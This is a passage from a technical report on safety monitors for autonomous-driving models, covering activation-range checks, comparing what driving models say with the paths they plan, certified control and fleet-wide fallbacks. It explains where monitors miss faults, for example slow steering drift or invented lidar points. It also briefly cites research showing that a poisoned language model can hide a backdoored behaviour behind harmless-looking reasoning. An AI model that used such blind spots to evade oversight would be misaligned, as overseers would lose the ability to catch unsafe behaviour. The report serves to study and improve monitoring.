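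The test drives were also short. The mirror check raised three false alarms in 35 normal laps of the second circuit, which took about 14 minutes, so the rate was about 13 an hour. It raised none in 30 laps of the first circuit, but those took only 18 minutes. When no event occurs in a given time, the usual 95% upper limit on its rate is three divided by that time, so the result on the first circuit is compatible with a rate of up to ten false alarms an hour.

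Some serious faults pass these checks. A model whose steering is stuck at zero passes the mirror check, because the opposite of zero is zero. If it is stuck at 5 degrees left, it fails the mirror check but passes the other four, which expect the output to stay the same. A model that ignores pedestrians in every version of the image passes all five. The mirror check can also fail a sound model on public roads, because a mirrored street has oncoming traffic on the wrong side and reversed writing on its signs, and the model may respond differently to it. Ayerdi and colleagues designed the checks for lane keeping and say that the mirror check would not suit overtaking.

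Newer work checks for contradictions without altering the image. Yu and colleagues cite VLA-FAIL, a 2026 monitor for robot-control models. It compares consecutive plans with each other and looks for unusual signals inside the network.

### Ranges of internal activations

An activation is the number that a neuron passes on to the next layer. A single bit flip in a weight can make activations enormous. For example, if the highest exponent bit of a 32-bit weight flips, a value of 0.5 becomes about 1.7 × 10³⁸. A monitor can record the normal range of activations and flag any run of the model in which an activation falls outside that range.

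*TERMon* (Sateesan and Dushku, 2026) reduces each run of a neural network to eight measurements. Two are the mean and spread of the input image's pixel values. Three are the average activation and share of zeros in the network's first layer, and the largest activation in a later layer. The last three describe how confident the output is. The monitor flags a run if any measurement is out of range. The ranges allow for 1% false alarms in total, divided equally among the two ends of all eight ranges, so each range excludes the lowest and highest 0.0625% of normal values. Checking the ranges takes two clock cycles on a small programmable chip, though in the prototype the main processor still computes the measurements.

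The TERMon experiments used an image classifier, not a driving model. The classifier sorts small photographs into ten classes with 84% accuracy, and TERMon flagged 1.03% of its normal inferences. The researchers then flipped up to 500 randomly chosen bits in its 32-bit weights, in three separate sequences, and saved six corrupted models from each. Of the 18 models, 8 kept their accuracy, and TERMon flagged their inferences no more often than the original's. The other 10 lost between 50 and 74 percentage points of accuracy, and TERMon flagged between 66.5% and 100% of their inferences, with an average of 88.1%.

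This is a good result for a check that never reads the weights, but it rests on little data. The ten harmful models came from only three sequences of random bit flips, and they are not independent cases because each sequence kept its earlier flips. None of the bits were chosen to cause harm or to evade the monitor. Vehicle computers often store weights in compact formats. With 8-bit floating-point weights, TERMon flagged every inference of the five harmful models. With 8-bit or 4-bit integer weights, even 500 random flips barely reduced accuracy, which left too few harmful cases to test.

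When TERMon detects a fault, it can do so faster than the repeated hashing described earlier, which left a corrupted model in control for up to 0.55 seconds even when run constantly. TERMon's basic rule raises an alarm when two of the last three inferences are flagged. At ten inferences per second, a corruption that affects every inference triggers the alarm after 0.2 seconds. In the weakest harmful case, 66.5% of inferences are flagged, so the chance of an alarm within 0.3 seconds is about 74% if the flags are independent.

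When the researchers gave the network photographs of house numbers, which belong to none of its ten classes, TERMon flagged 13.6% of them. It flagged 76.2% of photographs with severely altered contrast, but only 15.3% with severe fog and 4.1% with severe snow. The researchers also tested adversarial images, which are slightly changed to cause a wrong answer. TERMon flagged 16.1% of the successful ones made by one method and 1.3% of those made by another, which is hardly above its rate for ordinary photographs.

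Some ordinary photographs are also hard enough to leave the network unsure, and their measurements overlap with those of unfamiliar images. Sateesan and Dushku expanded a comparison detector from 8 measurements to 232, but its detection of house numbers rose only from 4.9% to 5.4%.

An assessor can miss this weakness if the maker reports only an overall score such as the AUROC, which is 1 for a perfect detector and 0.5 for guessing. One of TERMon's confidence measurements has an AUROC of 0.836 on house numbers but detects only 2.8% of them at a 1% false-alarm rate. Assessors should ask for the detection rate at the false-alarm rate that the car will use.

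A carmaker would also have to adapt TERMon, which keeps separate ranges for each predicted class, because a driving model produces a path instead of a class. The lack of classes may not matter much for detecting bit flips, since a single set of ranges for all classes detected corrupted weights equally well. If the model produces no class probabilities, the three confidence measurements need a substitute. Each new driving model needs new ranges, and the monitor's coverage can change with them.

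### False alarms over an hour and across a fleet

At 10 inferences per second, a car makes 36,000 inferences an hour, and a 1% false-alarm rate produces 360 false flags. A car cannot pull over every ten seconds, so the monitor has to combine flags before it acts. If each inference has an independent chance p of a flag, the chance that at least two of three are flagged is

P = 3p²(1 − p) + p³

For TERMon's measured rate of 1.03%, this gives about 0.00032. Each inference completes a new group of three, so about 11 groups an hour would trigger an alarm in a healthy car, which is still far too many if the response is an emergency stop.

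Sateesan and Dushku also calculate how a stricter rule performs, one that requires four flags in six inferences. It gives one false alarm per 9.2 million healthy inferences, or one in about 256 hours of driving. A hypothetical fleet that drives 30,000 hours a day would have about 117 false alarms a day. The rule is slower because four flags take at least 0.4 seconds, in which a car moving at 14 metres per second travels 5.6 metres. It also lowers the chance of an alarm within twelve inferences for the weakest harmful case, from at least 99% to 93.6%.

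These figures assume that each flag is independent of the last, so real cars would do worse. The assumption is reasonable for unrelated photographs, but a car's camera takes nearly the same picture ten times a second. If low sun pushes one frame out of range, it will probably push the next one out too.

Suppose false flags still make up 1% of inferences, but after each flag there is a 50% chance that the next frame is flagged too. The 360 flags an hour then fall into about 180 runs, and one run in eight lasts four frames or more. The rule that was supposed to give one false alarm in 256 hours would instead give about 22 an hour, or more than 650,000 a day across the fleet. If every disturbance lasted a full second, the 360 flags would form 36 runs of ten, and every run would set off the alarm.

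Sateesan and Dushku call for tests on ordered recordings for this reason. A manufacturer can run the monitor over continuous drives and count alarms per hour rather than per inference. The rule of three estimates the highest plausible false-alarm rate as three divided by the hours driven without a false alarm, so supporting a claim of one in 256 hours would take about 770 such hours of normal driving. Those hours should include tunnels, low sun and winter roads, since lasting disturbances cause most of the false alarms. Retraining the monitor on field data can remove familiar false alarms, but corrupted records could train it to accept a fault.

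### Driving models that state their reasons

Many recent driving models are end-to-end, meaning that one trained system turns sensor data directly into a planned path. Some, called vision-language-action models, also produce text about what they are doing. Alpamayo 1.5 generates a short explanation, such as "keep distance to the lead vehicle", and then a path for the next 6.4 seconds. This makes a new check possible, because a monitor can compare the text with the path and detect contradictions, such as an explanation that describes a stop followed by a path that accelerates.

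The comparison is useful only if the explanation makes sense. Yu and colleagues checked 150 explanations from Alpamayo 1.5 against the scene and found 50 of them unreliable. Of these, 43 relied on something the camera images did not support, such as a car ahead that was really in the next lane. Explanations were sound in 61 of 75 cases of lane keeping and 40 of 52 cases of following another vehicle, but in only 16 of 42 lane changes. The researchers chose scenes for variety, so these shares do not describe average driving.

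Of the 100 reliable explanations, 26 did not match the planned path. People judged 7 of these 26 paths unsafe, compared with 2 of the 74 paths that matched their explanations. A mismatch is therefore a warning sign, although most mismatches were harmless.

To automate the comparison, Yu and colleagues had a second model score how well the explanation and the path agreed, on a scale from 1 to 5. A score of 1 or 2 raised an alarm. At first the second model received only the path's coordinates and often mistook a bend in the road for a manoeuvre. In one case the explanation described a small move to the left, but the path ended 6.58 metres to the right of the car's original heading. The lane curved right, and within it the car had moved from 0.96 metres right of the centre to 0.54 metres left. When the second model also received the path's position within the lane, the best version, which used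 the language model Claude Opus 5.5, caught 21 of the 26 mismatches and wrongly flagged 4 of the 74 matching pairs. Without the lane data, it had caught 18 and wrongly flagged 15.

Four false alarms in 74 is about 5%. If ordinary traffic produced the same share, a car making ten plans a second would raise nearly 2,000 false alarms an hour. Using a smaller judge, Yu and colleagues tested a rule that requires two mismatches in a row before raising an alarm. The share of alarms that were correct rose from 58% to 88%, but the share of mismatches caught fell from 88% to 60%.

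Speed is another obstacle. One large judge took 3.75 seconds per pair, during which a car in town travels about 50 metres. The small judge took 30 seconds, and the researchers did not time the most accurate judge. A judge that returns probabilities without writing text took 0.1 seconds, close to what a car needs, but it wrongly flagged 22 of the 74 matching pairs. All the tests used recordings, so they do not show whether acting on the alarms would make the car safer.

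Another approach is to train the driving model so that its words and actions agree. Zhang, Shum and Breckon (2026), in *Commit2Drive*, report that the words of an earlier model, MindDrive, contradict its planned path on the vast majority of frames in a simulated benchmark. They blame training text that nobody checked against the recorded driving, and later training that rewards good paths but not the words.

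Their own model chooses one of four decisions (stop, slow down, keep speed or accelerate) and adds a target, such as the speed to reach. A fixed rule can derive the same kind of decision from any planned path. During training, the model learns to produce a suitable path for every decision that is safe and legal in the scene, including those that the expert in the training recordings did not take. In simulation, the model's stated decision differed from the one derived from its path in 1.8% of frames. Nothing enforces agreement between the two while the car drives, but the fixed rule could serve as a monitor without needing a language model.

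Agreement between a model's stated decisions and its driving is not enough to show that it drives well. Zhang and colleagues' model did what it stated on 98.2% of frames but completed only 56% of the test routes within the time limit. The four decisions also cover only speed, so a model that outputs "keep speed" and steers into a kerb at constant speed counts as consistent.

Researchers also disagree about whether the text influences the driving. Yu and colleagues summarise several 2026 studies on this. VLADriveBench found that reasoning shapes the actions of Alpamayo 1.5 but not those of another model, ORION. Foutter and colleagues found that further training often improved the paths of Alpamayo models while their explanations stayed the same or got worse. Severi and colleagues showed that a language model with poisoned training data can carry out a hidden behaviour while its stated reasoning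 looks harmless. A monitor that reads only the reasoning would miss this, so monitors need to compare the reasoning with the planned path.

### How far a model can assess itself

Most of these methods check the driving model using the model itself or close copies of it. The model's internal signals are available before the command reaches the wheels, and they can reveal damaged weights while the camera images still look normal. Reading eight measurements takes very little computation compared with running a second driving model, and no extra sensor is needed.

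The main objection is that the driving and the assessment can fail together, as with CARIL's self-assessed steering. Gaps in the training data affect every member of an ensemble. A vision-language-action model that mistakes a parked lorry for open road may write "keep lane" and plan a matching path, so comparing the two will not reveal the error. Of the 15 unsafe paths from hazardous scenes in Yu and colleagues' set, 5 agreed with the accompanying explanations.

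Networks can also be confident about inputs unlike anything in their training data. Stocco and colleagues considered the confidence values of complex networks unreliable, so they chose to monitor the images instead.

TERMon's figures imply that a designer should give an alarm much more weight than its absence. Suppose 1% of inputs are unfamiliar and the monitor flags 13.6% of those, as it did with house numbers, and 1.03% of the rest. A flag then raises the chance that an input is unfamiliar from 1% to about 12%, which is enough to justify slowing down or recording the event, but hardly an emergency stop. The absence of a flag lowers the chance only to 0.87%. A car should therefore never use its model's confidence to overrule another alarm, such as one from a radar detecting an obstacle ahead.

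## Checking commands before they reach the steering and brakes

A radar measures the road without using the driving model, so its readings can conflict with the model's output. A car needs evidence from outside the model to catch bad commands, but the kind of evidence depends on the fault.

A motion check compares the command with the car's measured motion to find faults in the steering, brakes and motion sensors. If the driving model is corrupted but the steering works, the car can pass this check right up to a collision. A command check tests whether the command is safe in the car's current surroundings, so it requires the positions of other vehicles, people and kerbs.

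### Whether the car moved as commanded

A motion check for steering can use the two-wheel reference model from the first section, which predicts the yaw rate r, or rate of turn:

r = v · tan δ / L

At 15 metres per second, with the wheels at 2 degrees and 2.8 metres between the axles, the car should turn at 0.187 radians per second. If the motion sensor measures 0.10, the residual is 0.087.

A pothole can cause one large residual, so the monitor adds up the evidence over several samples:

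S = max(0, S + |residual| − 0.02)

S starts at zero, and the alarm sounds when it exceeds 0.3. The 0.02 is an allowance for ordinary errors. A residual below 0.02 lowers S, but never below zero, so an hour of fault-free driving does not delay the alarm when a fault appears. In the example each sample adds 0.067, so S is 0.268 after four samples and 0.335 after the fifth, when the alarm sounds. At ten samples per second that takes half a second, in which the car travels 7.5 metres.

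Now suppose the yaw rate is wrong by a constant 0.02 radians per second. Each sample adds 0.02 and subtracts 0.02, so S stays at zero and the alarm never sounds. If nothing corrects the error e, the car drifts sideways by

y = ½ · v · e · t² = ½ · 15 · 0.02 · 3² = 1.35 metres

in three seconds. A car 1.8 metres wide in the middle of a 3.5-metre lane has 0.85 metres to spare on each side, so it crosses the line after about 2.4 seconds. An offset of about 0.2 degrees in the front wheels is enough to cause this. A sound driving model would normally see the drift and steer back, so the error is most dangerous when the model is also at fault or cannot see the lane lines.

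Lowering the allowance to 0.01 helps little. At ten samples per second, S would take three seconds to reach 0.3, and by then the car would already have moved the 1.35 metres. A better method keeps the sign of the residual and runs one sum for errors to the left and another for errors to the right, so that random noise mostly cancels while a steady error accumulates. The designer can also compare the car's position in the lane with the planned path, because small errors in turning add up to a visible error in position. An alarm set at half a metre would sound after 1.8 seconds.

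The reference model is also inaccurate because its formula ignores the tyres' sideways slip. Most cars turn less than it predicts as they go faster. Engineers often correct for this by dividing the prediction by 1 + (v/c)², where c is a speed that depends on the car. If c is 25 metres per second, a healthy car in the example turns at 0.138 radians per second. Without the correction, this leaves a residual of about 0.05, and the monitor would raise a false alarm on the eleventh sample. Load, tyre wear and wet roads also affect how the car turns, so the allowance has to come from measurements on the actual vehicle.

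A motion check for the brakes compares the requested deceleration with the measured deceleration. It needs an estimate of the slope, because a 5% descent reduces deceleration by about 0.5 metres per second squared.

### Authenticating commands on the vehicle's network

A command can also change on its way from the driving computer to the actuators. Many control units in a car share a network called a CAN bus, whose basic protocol does not identify the sender, so any unit on the network, including one that an intruder controls, can send a message that looks like a steering command.

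Message authentication lets the steering and brake units detect forged commands. The sending and receiving units share a secret key. The sender computes a short code from the command, a counter and the key, and attaches it to the message. The receiver repeats the calculation and accepts the command only if the codes match and the counter has advanced. The counter prevents an intruder from reusing a recorded command. A digital signature would also work, but it takes more computation and space, which matters at 100 commands per second.

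A classic CAN message holds only 8 bytes, so manufacturers shorten the authentication code. A random guess at a 24-bit code succeeds about once in 17 million attempts. An intruder making 100 guesses per second would need about 47 hours on average, and the receiver can raise an alarm after the first few failures.

If an intruder without the key replaced a braking command with an acceleration command, authentication would catch the substitution. A braking command that arrives late would still pass, because its code remains valid, so the receiver also needs a time limit. For instance, it could switch to the fallback if five commands in a row fail to arrive.

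An authentication code shows only which unit sent a command and that nobody altered it afterwards, like the signature on a position report. It doesn't show that the command is safe. If the driving model plans a path into oncoming traffic, the sending unit still attaches a correct code to the resulting steering command.

The steering unit can also use fixed limits to reject any command that would turn the car too sharply for its speed. These limits are easy to verify, and they catch absurd values, such as those a flipped exponent bit can produce. But the 2-degree command in the example causes a sideways acceleration of only 2.8 metres per second squared, which is normal in a bend. On a straight road, the same command moves the car 3.2 metres sideways in 1.5 seconds, almost into the middle of the next lane. Whether the command is safe depends on the road, and the steering unit has no information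 about the road.

### A complex controller with a simple checker

Aircraft designers faced a similar problem with flight controls too complex to verify completely. *Certified Control* (Jackson, Richmond and colleagues, 2021) describes the Boeing 777's solution. A complex controller flies the aircraft efficiently in a wide range of conditions, while a second controller, based on the older and simpler 747, keeps it within limits the 747 could handle.

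The Simplex architecture generalises this. The designer defines a recovery region, the set of states from which the simple controller can still bring the system to safety. The complex controller can issue any command inside this region, and the simple one takes over at the boundary. For a car approaching a stationary obstacle at 50 km/h, the boundary is the distance it needs to stop. If it brakes at 8 metres per second squared and the brakes respond after 0.3 seconds, that distance is about 16 metres.

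This works only if the simple controller has an accurate distance to the obstacle. An aircraft measures its speed and altitude with instruments, but a car generally uses neural networks to find pedestrians and other vehicles. If both controllers rely on the same networks and the networks miss a pedestrian, the simple controller will not intervene.

Jackson and colleagues rejected giving the checker its own, simpler perception because they want a checker with three properties that seem to conflict. It should be verifiable, which means small enough for a mathematical proof or exhaustive testing. It should also be tolerant, intervening only when there is danger, and sensitive, preventing collisions in a wide range of conditions instead of only making them less severe.

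Snow shows why it is hard to make a checker both accurate and simple enough to verify. Snowflakes reflect some of a lidar's laser pulses, and a simple checker might brake when a set share of the reflections comes from close by. With the limit at 90%, it would not brake for snow, but it would also miss a motorcycle, which may block less than a tenth of the view. A low limit would detect the motorcycle but also stop the car for snow on an empty road. Telling snowflakes from motorcycles takes a more complex algorithm, which makes the checker hard to verify.

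The argument is less conclusive than it may appear. Jackson and colleagues accept that automatic emergency brakes in ordinary cars are useful, even though they often act too late to prevent a collision. A second, unverified perception system can also catch many of the main one's errors. It cannot provide a proof, so its maker has to show by testing how often both systems fail together.

### Certified control

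Jackson and colleagues propose moving the difficult work from the monitor back to the main controller. The controller must support each action it proposes with a certificate, a package of evidence that the action is safe. The monitor only checks the certificate, and checking an answer is often much easier than finding it, as with a crossword.

For driving straight ahead, the certificate contains lidar points that the controller has selected after removing the ones it attributes to snow. Each point shows that the laser travelled unobstructed from the sensor to the place where it was reflected. The monitor makes three tests:

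- Distance: every point lies beyond the car's stopping distance.
- Spread: the points reach from one edge of the lane to the other and from bottom to top.
- Density: no gap between neighbouring points exceeds a fixed limit.

If all three hold, no obstacle that is both wider and taller than the largest gaps between the points can lie within the stopping distance. The controller can use any method to select the points, including a neural network. If the controller wrongly discards the reflections from a fallen branch as snow, it leaves a gap between the points, the density test fails, and the monitor blocks the action.

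A corrupted controller could invent lidar points. In the proposal, the lidar unit signs its readings so that the controller can select readings but cannot alter them. The signature would also have to cover the time of the measurement, or the controller could reuse an old scan of an empty road.

#### What the evaluation found

The researchers tested the lidar monitor on a one-tenth-scale car. They dropped confetti in front of it to imitate snow, and the monitor accepted the certificate as long as the road beyond was clear. They then altered the controller to ignore plastic cables, which stood in for branches, and the monitor rejected the certificate. These tests show that the idea works, but they don't estimate how often the monitor would brake unnecessarily or miss an obstacle on a real road.

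The monitor took 32 lines of code and the controller 2,162. The difference is much smaller without the two general-purpose libraries that account for 2,064 of the controller's lines, which leaves 98 lines to generate the certificate. An earlier version, described by Chow, Richmond and colleagues in *Certified Control*, had 82 lines for the monitor and 2,231 for the controller. The 32-line monitor is short enough to prove correct, and Jackson and colleagues did so by hand. They also used an automatic solver to confirm that the tests rule out an obstacle, for sets of up to 100 points. The proof does not cover the Python interpreter or the operating system on which the monitor runs, and a fault in either could defeat the monitor.

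The size of the permitted gaps determines which obstacles a valid certificate can rule out. Chow and colleagues give a setting that rules out obstacles at least 90 centimetres wide at 96 metres, the stopping distance from 70 mph. They note that this would rule out a car but not a motorcycle. The vertical gaps are a bigger problem. The rows of their 16-row lidar are 2 degrees apart, which leaves gaps of almost 0.9 metres at a distance of 25 metres and more than 3 metres at 96 metres, where a whole car could fit between two rows. Newer sensors have more rows, but an assessor should still ask for the smallest obstacle width and height the system can detect.

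Lane markings were harder to check. Chow and colleagues' lane certificate contains the camera image and the controller's proposed lane lines. The monitor tests whether the lines are parallel and the right distance apart, then whether they match bright edges in the image. On recordings from cars that used openpilot, an open-source driving system, the monitor caught several wrong lane lines. It also rejected correct ones when queuing cars hid the markings or the paint had faded. Each check took 0.18 seconds on a laptop, which is too slow for a car that makes ten plans per second.

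Some false lane lines are parallel, such as the edges of a band of sunlight along a concrete barrier. The researchers therefore added lidar points to the certificate to show that the lines lie on the ground. When they raised one line of tape on a platform, the monitor rejected it. But the controller also supplied the ground estimate without evidence, so a wrong estimate could still let a false line through.

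#### Limits of the approach

The monitor does not protect the lidar or the actuators. If the lidar has a blind spot or someone sends it false light pulses, it will sign wrong readings. Jackson and colleagues suggest that the monitor could take readings from its own sensor, which would help when only one of the two sensors is at fault.

A certificate that a space is empty also does not cover what will move into it. A cyclist approaching from a side street may be outside the lane when the monitor checks the certificate and in front of the car a second later. The monitor cannot tell a paper bag from a rock of the same size, so it will stop for both.

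The design can also stop a car that is in no danger. If a fault keeps the controller from producing a good certificate, the monitor blocks its action even if the action is safe. The researchers consider this reasonable when the software has failed, but admit that it is a problem when the intervention itself is risky.

Modern end-to-end driving models pose a more basic difficulty because they may not produce evidence that a small program can check. A manufacturer can train the model to output such evidence or add a separate component that finds it. More recent work still separates proposing a plan from checking it. *Planning to Stop* (2026) does this for robots that must stop at a goal, and guarantees a limited stretch of motion if the geometric bounds are valid and the controller carries out the certified plan. A motion check can test on the road whether the controller is carrying out the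 plan.

### Independent layers in commercial systems

Waymo, Mobileye and NVIDIA all describe a separate check on the main driving system, but they mean different things by it.

According to Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026), an onboard validation layer checks every proposed path against physical limits and traffic laws, and blocks paths that risk a collision. Waymo describes the layer as independent and separate, but also as AI-based, and mentions reinforcement learning, which trains software by reward and penalty. In Jackson and colleagues' terms, such a layer can be tolerant and sensitive but would be very hard to verify.

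The validation layer's independence is also uncertain. Waymo explains in its 2025 account that the foundation model behind its driving system produces both the vehicle's paths and signals for validating them. The model also produces the compact list of objects and road features that makes validation possible. If the model misses a pedestrian, the path may lead through the pedestrian and the list may show an empty road. An assessor should first ask whether the validation layer has its own way of detecting obstacles, because neither account states this.

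Mobileye, which makes driver-assistance and self-driving systems, puts more emphasis on separate sensing. Its annual report for 2025 describes one subsystem that perceives the road with cameras and another that uses radar and lidar. In its planned Chauffeur system for private cars, the two subsystems run on separate circuit boards. Mobileye's *True Redundancy* describes two development cars, one that drives with cameras alone and one that drives with radar and lidar alone. They are useful evidence that each subsystem can drive a car without the other.

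Mobileye combines its subsystems under a rule called Primary, Guardian, Fallback. The Guardian checks the Primary's output and, if it is wrong, rejects it so that the Fallback takes over. If only the Guardian is wrong, it may reject a good output, but the Fallback's output is also good. If only the Fallback is wrong, the car doesn't use it, because the Guardian accepts the Primary's output. Mobileye concludes that the system fails only if two subsystems fail at once, and claims a "quadratic improvement" in precision.

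A second subsystem helps less the more often it fails for the same reason as the first. Suppose each misses one obstacle in 10,000. If the misses are unrelated, both will miss the same obstacle once in 100 million. But if 1% of one subsystem's misses have a cause that also makes the other miss, such as heavy spray or a shared map error, both will miss about one obstacle in a million, a hundred times as many. Manufacturers should therefore measure joint failures directly rather than multiply the separate rates.

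Mobileye also uses rules that are not learned. Mobileye's *Compound AI* (2025) presents Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, or RSS, as a set of safety principles built into the software. One of them makes the car brake when the gap to the vehicle ahead falls below a minimum:

d = v·ρ + ½·a·ρ² + (v + a·ρ)² / (2b) − u² / (2B)

Here v and u are the speeds of the rear and front cars, ρ is the response time, a is the most the rear car may accelerate during that time, b is the braking it can guarantee, and B is the hardest the front car may brake. With both cars at 50 km/h, a response time of 0.5 seconds, and a = 2, b = 4 and B = 8 metres per second squared, the gap must be at least 23 metres. If the response takes 1.5 seconds, the gap must be at least 47 metres, so a car with a slow monitor has to keep a larger gap.

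Such a rule is simple to verify, and a bit flip in the driving model does not affect it. But the two speeds and the gap come from perception, so if the car does not detect the vehicle ahead, it has no gap to compare with the minimum.

NVIDIA uses two complete driving systems in the Mercedes-Benz CLA. An end-to-end AI system does the core driving, and a parallel "classical" system adds redundancy and safety limits. According to NVIDIA, the redundancy covers sensing, planning and execution, not just a check on the finished path. A classical planner is easier to inspect than a neural network. However, the classical system may still use neural networks for perception, so a flaw in a shared camera or shared training data could cause errors in both systems.

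None of these descriptions gives a measured rate of missed dangers or needless interventions for the checking layer alone. They show that the companies consider such a layer necessary, but the companies would still need to show its coverage in a safety case.

### The time budget

A check is useful only if the car can still act on the alarm. At 50 km/h, or 13.9 metres per second, the distance from the start of a fault to a standstill is

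D = v · (t₁ + t₂ + t₃) + v² / (2b)

where t₁ is the detection delay, t₂ the time to choose a response, t₃ the time the brakes need to build up force, and b the deceleration. The table assumes 0.1 seconds for the decision and 0.2 seconds for the brakes, with a deceleration of 8 metres per second squared on a dry road and 4 on a slippery one.

| Check | Detection delay | Distance before braking | Total, dry road | Total, slippery road |
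|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation ranges, two flags in three | 0.2 s | 7 m | 19 m | 31 m |
| Yaw-rate sum, ten samples per second | 0.5 s | 11 m | 23 m | 35 m |
| Hash every second, worst case | 1.25 s | 22 m | 34 m | 46 m |
| Hash every 5 seconds, worst case | 5.25 s | 77 m | 89 m | 101 m |

A designer can also start from the clear distance ahead and calculate how much time is left for detection. With 25 metres, a car on a dry surface has about 0.6 seconds. On the slippery road, braking alone takes 24 metres, and the other two delays use up more than the remaining metre. No monitor is fast enough in that case, so the car has to be driving more slowly before anything goes wrong.

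Steering faults leave even less time. If the front wheels turn 2 degrees by mistake on a straight road at 50 km/h, the side of the car crosses the lane line after about 0.8 seconds. The yaw-rate alarm takes 0.5 seconds, and choosing and making a correction could easily take another 0.3. Repeated hashing is too slow at any interval in the table, although it remains useful for faults that cause harm gradually. A command check can instead block a bad path before the wheels turn.

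### Choosing a fallback

After the alarm, the car can slow down, switch to a backup, pull over or stop in its lane. The right choice depends on which parts of the car still work.

| Response | What must still work | Advantage | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow down | Driving model, steering and brakes | A false alarm costs little | The car keeps using a model that may be corrupted |
| Switch to a backup | Backup model, its sensors and the actuators | The trip can continue | The same fault may affect the backup |
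| Pull over | Perception and steering, for perhaps half a minute | The car leaves the traffic | There may be no free space, and the manoeuvre itself needs good driving |
| Stop in lane | Brakes and enough steering to stay in lane | It needs the fewest working parts | Others may hit the car, and it blocks the road |

Slowing from 50 to 30 km/h cuts the dry braking distance from 12 metres to about 4, so it is a sensible response to weak evidence, such as a single flag from a confidence monitor. A hash mismatch is much stronger evidence that the weights are wrong, and switching to a verified backup model is then the better response, as in the QCar experiment. But a backup trained on the same data will not help in fog that neither model has learned to handle, or when the steering motor they both depend on fails. A monitor should therefore specify the type of alarm it raises.

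The designs companies describe usually treat pulling over as the goal. For cars whose driver need not watch the road, Mobileye describes a manoeuvre that stops the car safely at the roadside if the driver does not take over. A driverless car can stop completely and request help with decisions from a remote operator. TrustMotion's *E/E Architectures on the Way to Level 4*, from a supplier's website, notes that a car, unlike an aircraft, can quickly reach a safe place such as an emergency lane. Many motorways have such a lane, but city streets full of parked cars and many tunnels and bridges do not.

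The car can save time by preparing its fallback before it needs it. If each new plan includes a checked way to stop, the actuators can carry out the last approved stopping plan when the next plan fails its check. The stored stopping plan needs an expiry time, because a cyclist may have moved into the car's path since the check. The program that decides when to switch to the fallback must keep working despite the fault that triggered the alarm, which is a reason to run it on a separate processor with its own power supply.

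### When many cars stop together

Stopping in its lane can be safe for one car but harmful when hundreds do it at once. A power failure in San Francisco on 20 December 2025 showed that this can happen even when no model has been corrupted.

The outage cut power to nearly a third of the city, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo had programmed its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but in some cases a car first sends a remote worker a request to confirm its choice. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, and they sent so many requests at once that a backlog formed. Waymo acknowledges that slow responses added to congestion on already overloaded streets.

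Bloomberg Government's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025) reports that videos showed several cars stopped in the middle of the street with their hazard lights flashing. A commentary from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society observes that some robotaxis were blocking others. To clear such a jam, someone has to move particular cars first, which is difficult if the remote system handles each car separately.

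A backlog of requests can build up quickly. Suppose a fleet of 1,000 cars normally sends one request per car per hour, and the remote staff can answer 2,400 per hour. During an outage, each moving car sends six requests per hour. The backlog grows until 600 cars are stopped, because the other 400 then send exactly the 2,400 requests per hour that the staff can answer. Each stopped car waits about 15 minutes, even though every car and worker is following the rules.

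Waymo had introduced the confirmation requests as a precaution when its fleet was small, and says they worked well in smaller outages. During this outage, it suspended the service, told the cars to pull over and park, and brought them back to their depots in waves. It then announced an update that tells cars about regional outages so they can cross junctions with failed traffic lights more decisively. The month before, Waymo (2025) had announced that the inspection company TÜV SÜD had completed an independent audit of its remote assistance programme, but even a sound audit against industry practice may not cover a city-wide surge in requests.

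The update addresses power cuts, but other events could produce the same surge in requests. In Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025), Philip Koopman, an engineering professor at Carnegie Mellon University, argues that regulators should demand proof that the cars would cope with an earthquake. An earthquake would be a harder test because it could also disrupt the mobile network that carries the requests while ambulances and fire engines need the roads.

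Monitors can cause a surge themselves. Sudden fog, or an update that sets an alarm threshold too low, can trigger the same alarm in every car in a district. A false-alarm rate measured on single cars does not show whether alarms will occur together. One false stop per 256 hours of driving means about four stops per hour in a fleet of 1,000 active cars. A city can absorb these stops if they are spread out, but not if they all occur on the same bridge.

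Manufacturers can limit the damage by installing monitor updates in a few cars first and by giving each car a safe default for when no remote worker answers in time. They can also run simulated drills in which every car in the fleet raises an alarm in the same minute. The cars should still be able to brake at once for an immediate danger. For less urgent alarms, a central system can direct them to different parking places and keep emergency routes clear, as long as the cars can work without it when the network fails.

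## Keeping false vehicle reports out of traffic servers

A central system needs the correct locations of stopped cars to send them to different parking places. Traffic servers need correct vehicle locations all day, because a false report can reroute other drivers or change their traffic lights, even when their own cars are working properly.

### What vehicles report

Cars most often report their position and speed. In Europe, a car that encounters a hazard such as a crash or a traffic jam can also send a Decentralized Environmental Notification Message, which gives the hazard's type and location. Buses and ambulances can request a green light at traffic signals.

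Servers combine these reports to estimate speeds and queue lengths, forecast traffic, suggest routes, warn drivers and time traffic signals. *Data Poisoning Attacks in Intelligent Transportation Systems*, by Wang, Wang and Ban, describes how a wrong queue length leads to bad signal timing and how a wrong travel time can send cars onto a road that is already congested.

Vehicles and roadside stations can communicate directly by radio, which is known as V2X (vehicle-to-everything) communication. *Performance Evaluation of V2X Communication Using Large-Scale Traffic Data* (2026) describes its real-world deployment as limited despite decades of research. Servers also receive data over the mobile network from navigation apps and cars' built-in modems.

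### One report on its way to the server

Suppose a car reports 5 km/h on a road where traffic is moving at 50. The receiver first authenticates the message. A vehicle-to-everything (V2X) sender holds a certificate from a recognised authority and signs each message with the matching key. The receiver verifies the signature and checks that the message is recent. It also checks that the certificate permits this type of message, so a private car cannot make a valid request for ambulance priority.

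A car that uploads reports over the mobile network typically proves its identity to the manufacturer's server, which may then pass the data to a traffic operator. In that case the operator can authenticate the manufacturer but not the individual car, so the manufacturer has to do the checking.

An authenticated report that a car is moving at 5 km/h can still be false. ETSI's *Intelligent Transport Systems (ITS); Security; Misbehaviour Reporting service; Release 2* (2026) uses the term misbehaviour for sending false or misleading information with a valid certificate, whether or not it is deliberate, so the same checks cover a broken speed sensor and an attacker. The standard sorts the checks into five classes. The last column of the table lists false reports that each class can miss.

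| Class | What the receiver compares | Example of a contradiction | What can still pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Values within one message | The speed is too high for this type of vehicle | A false but ordinary speed |
| 2 | The message and earlier ones from the same sender | The change of position does not match the speed | A consistent series of false positions and speeds |
| 3 | The message and a map or other local knowledge | The position is inside a building | A false position on a real road |
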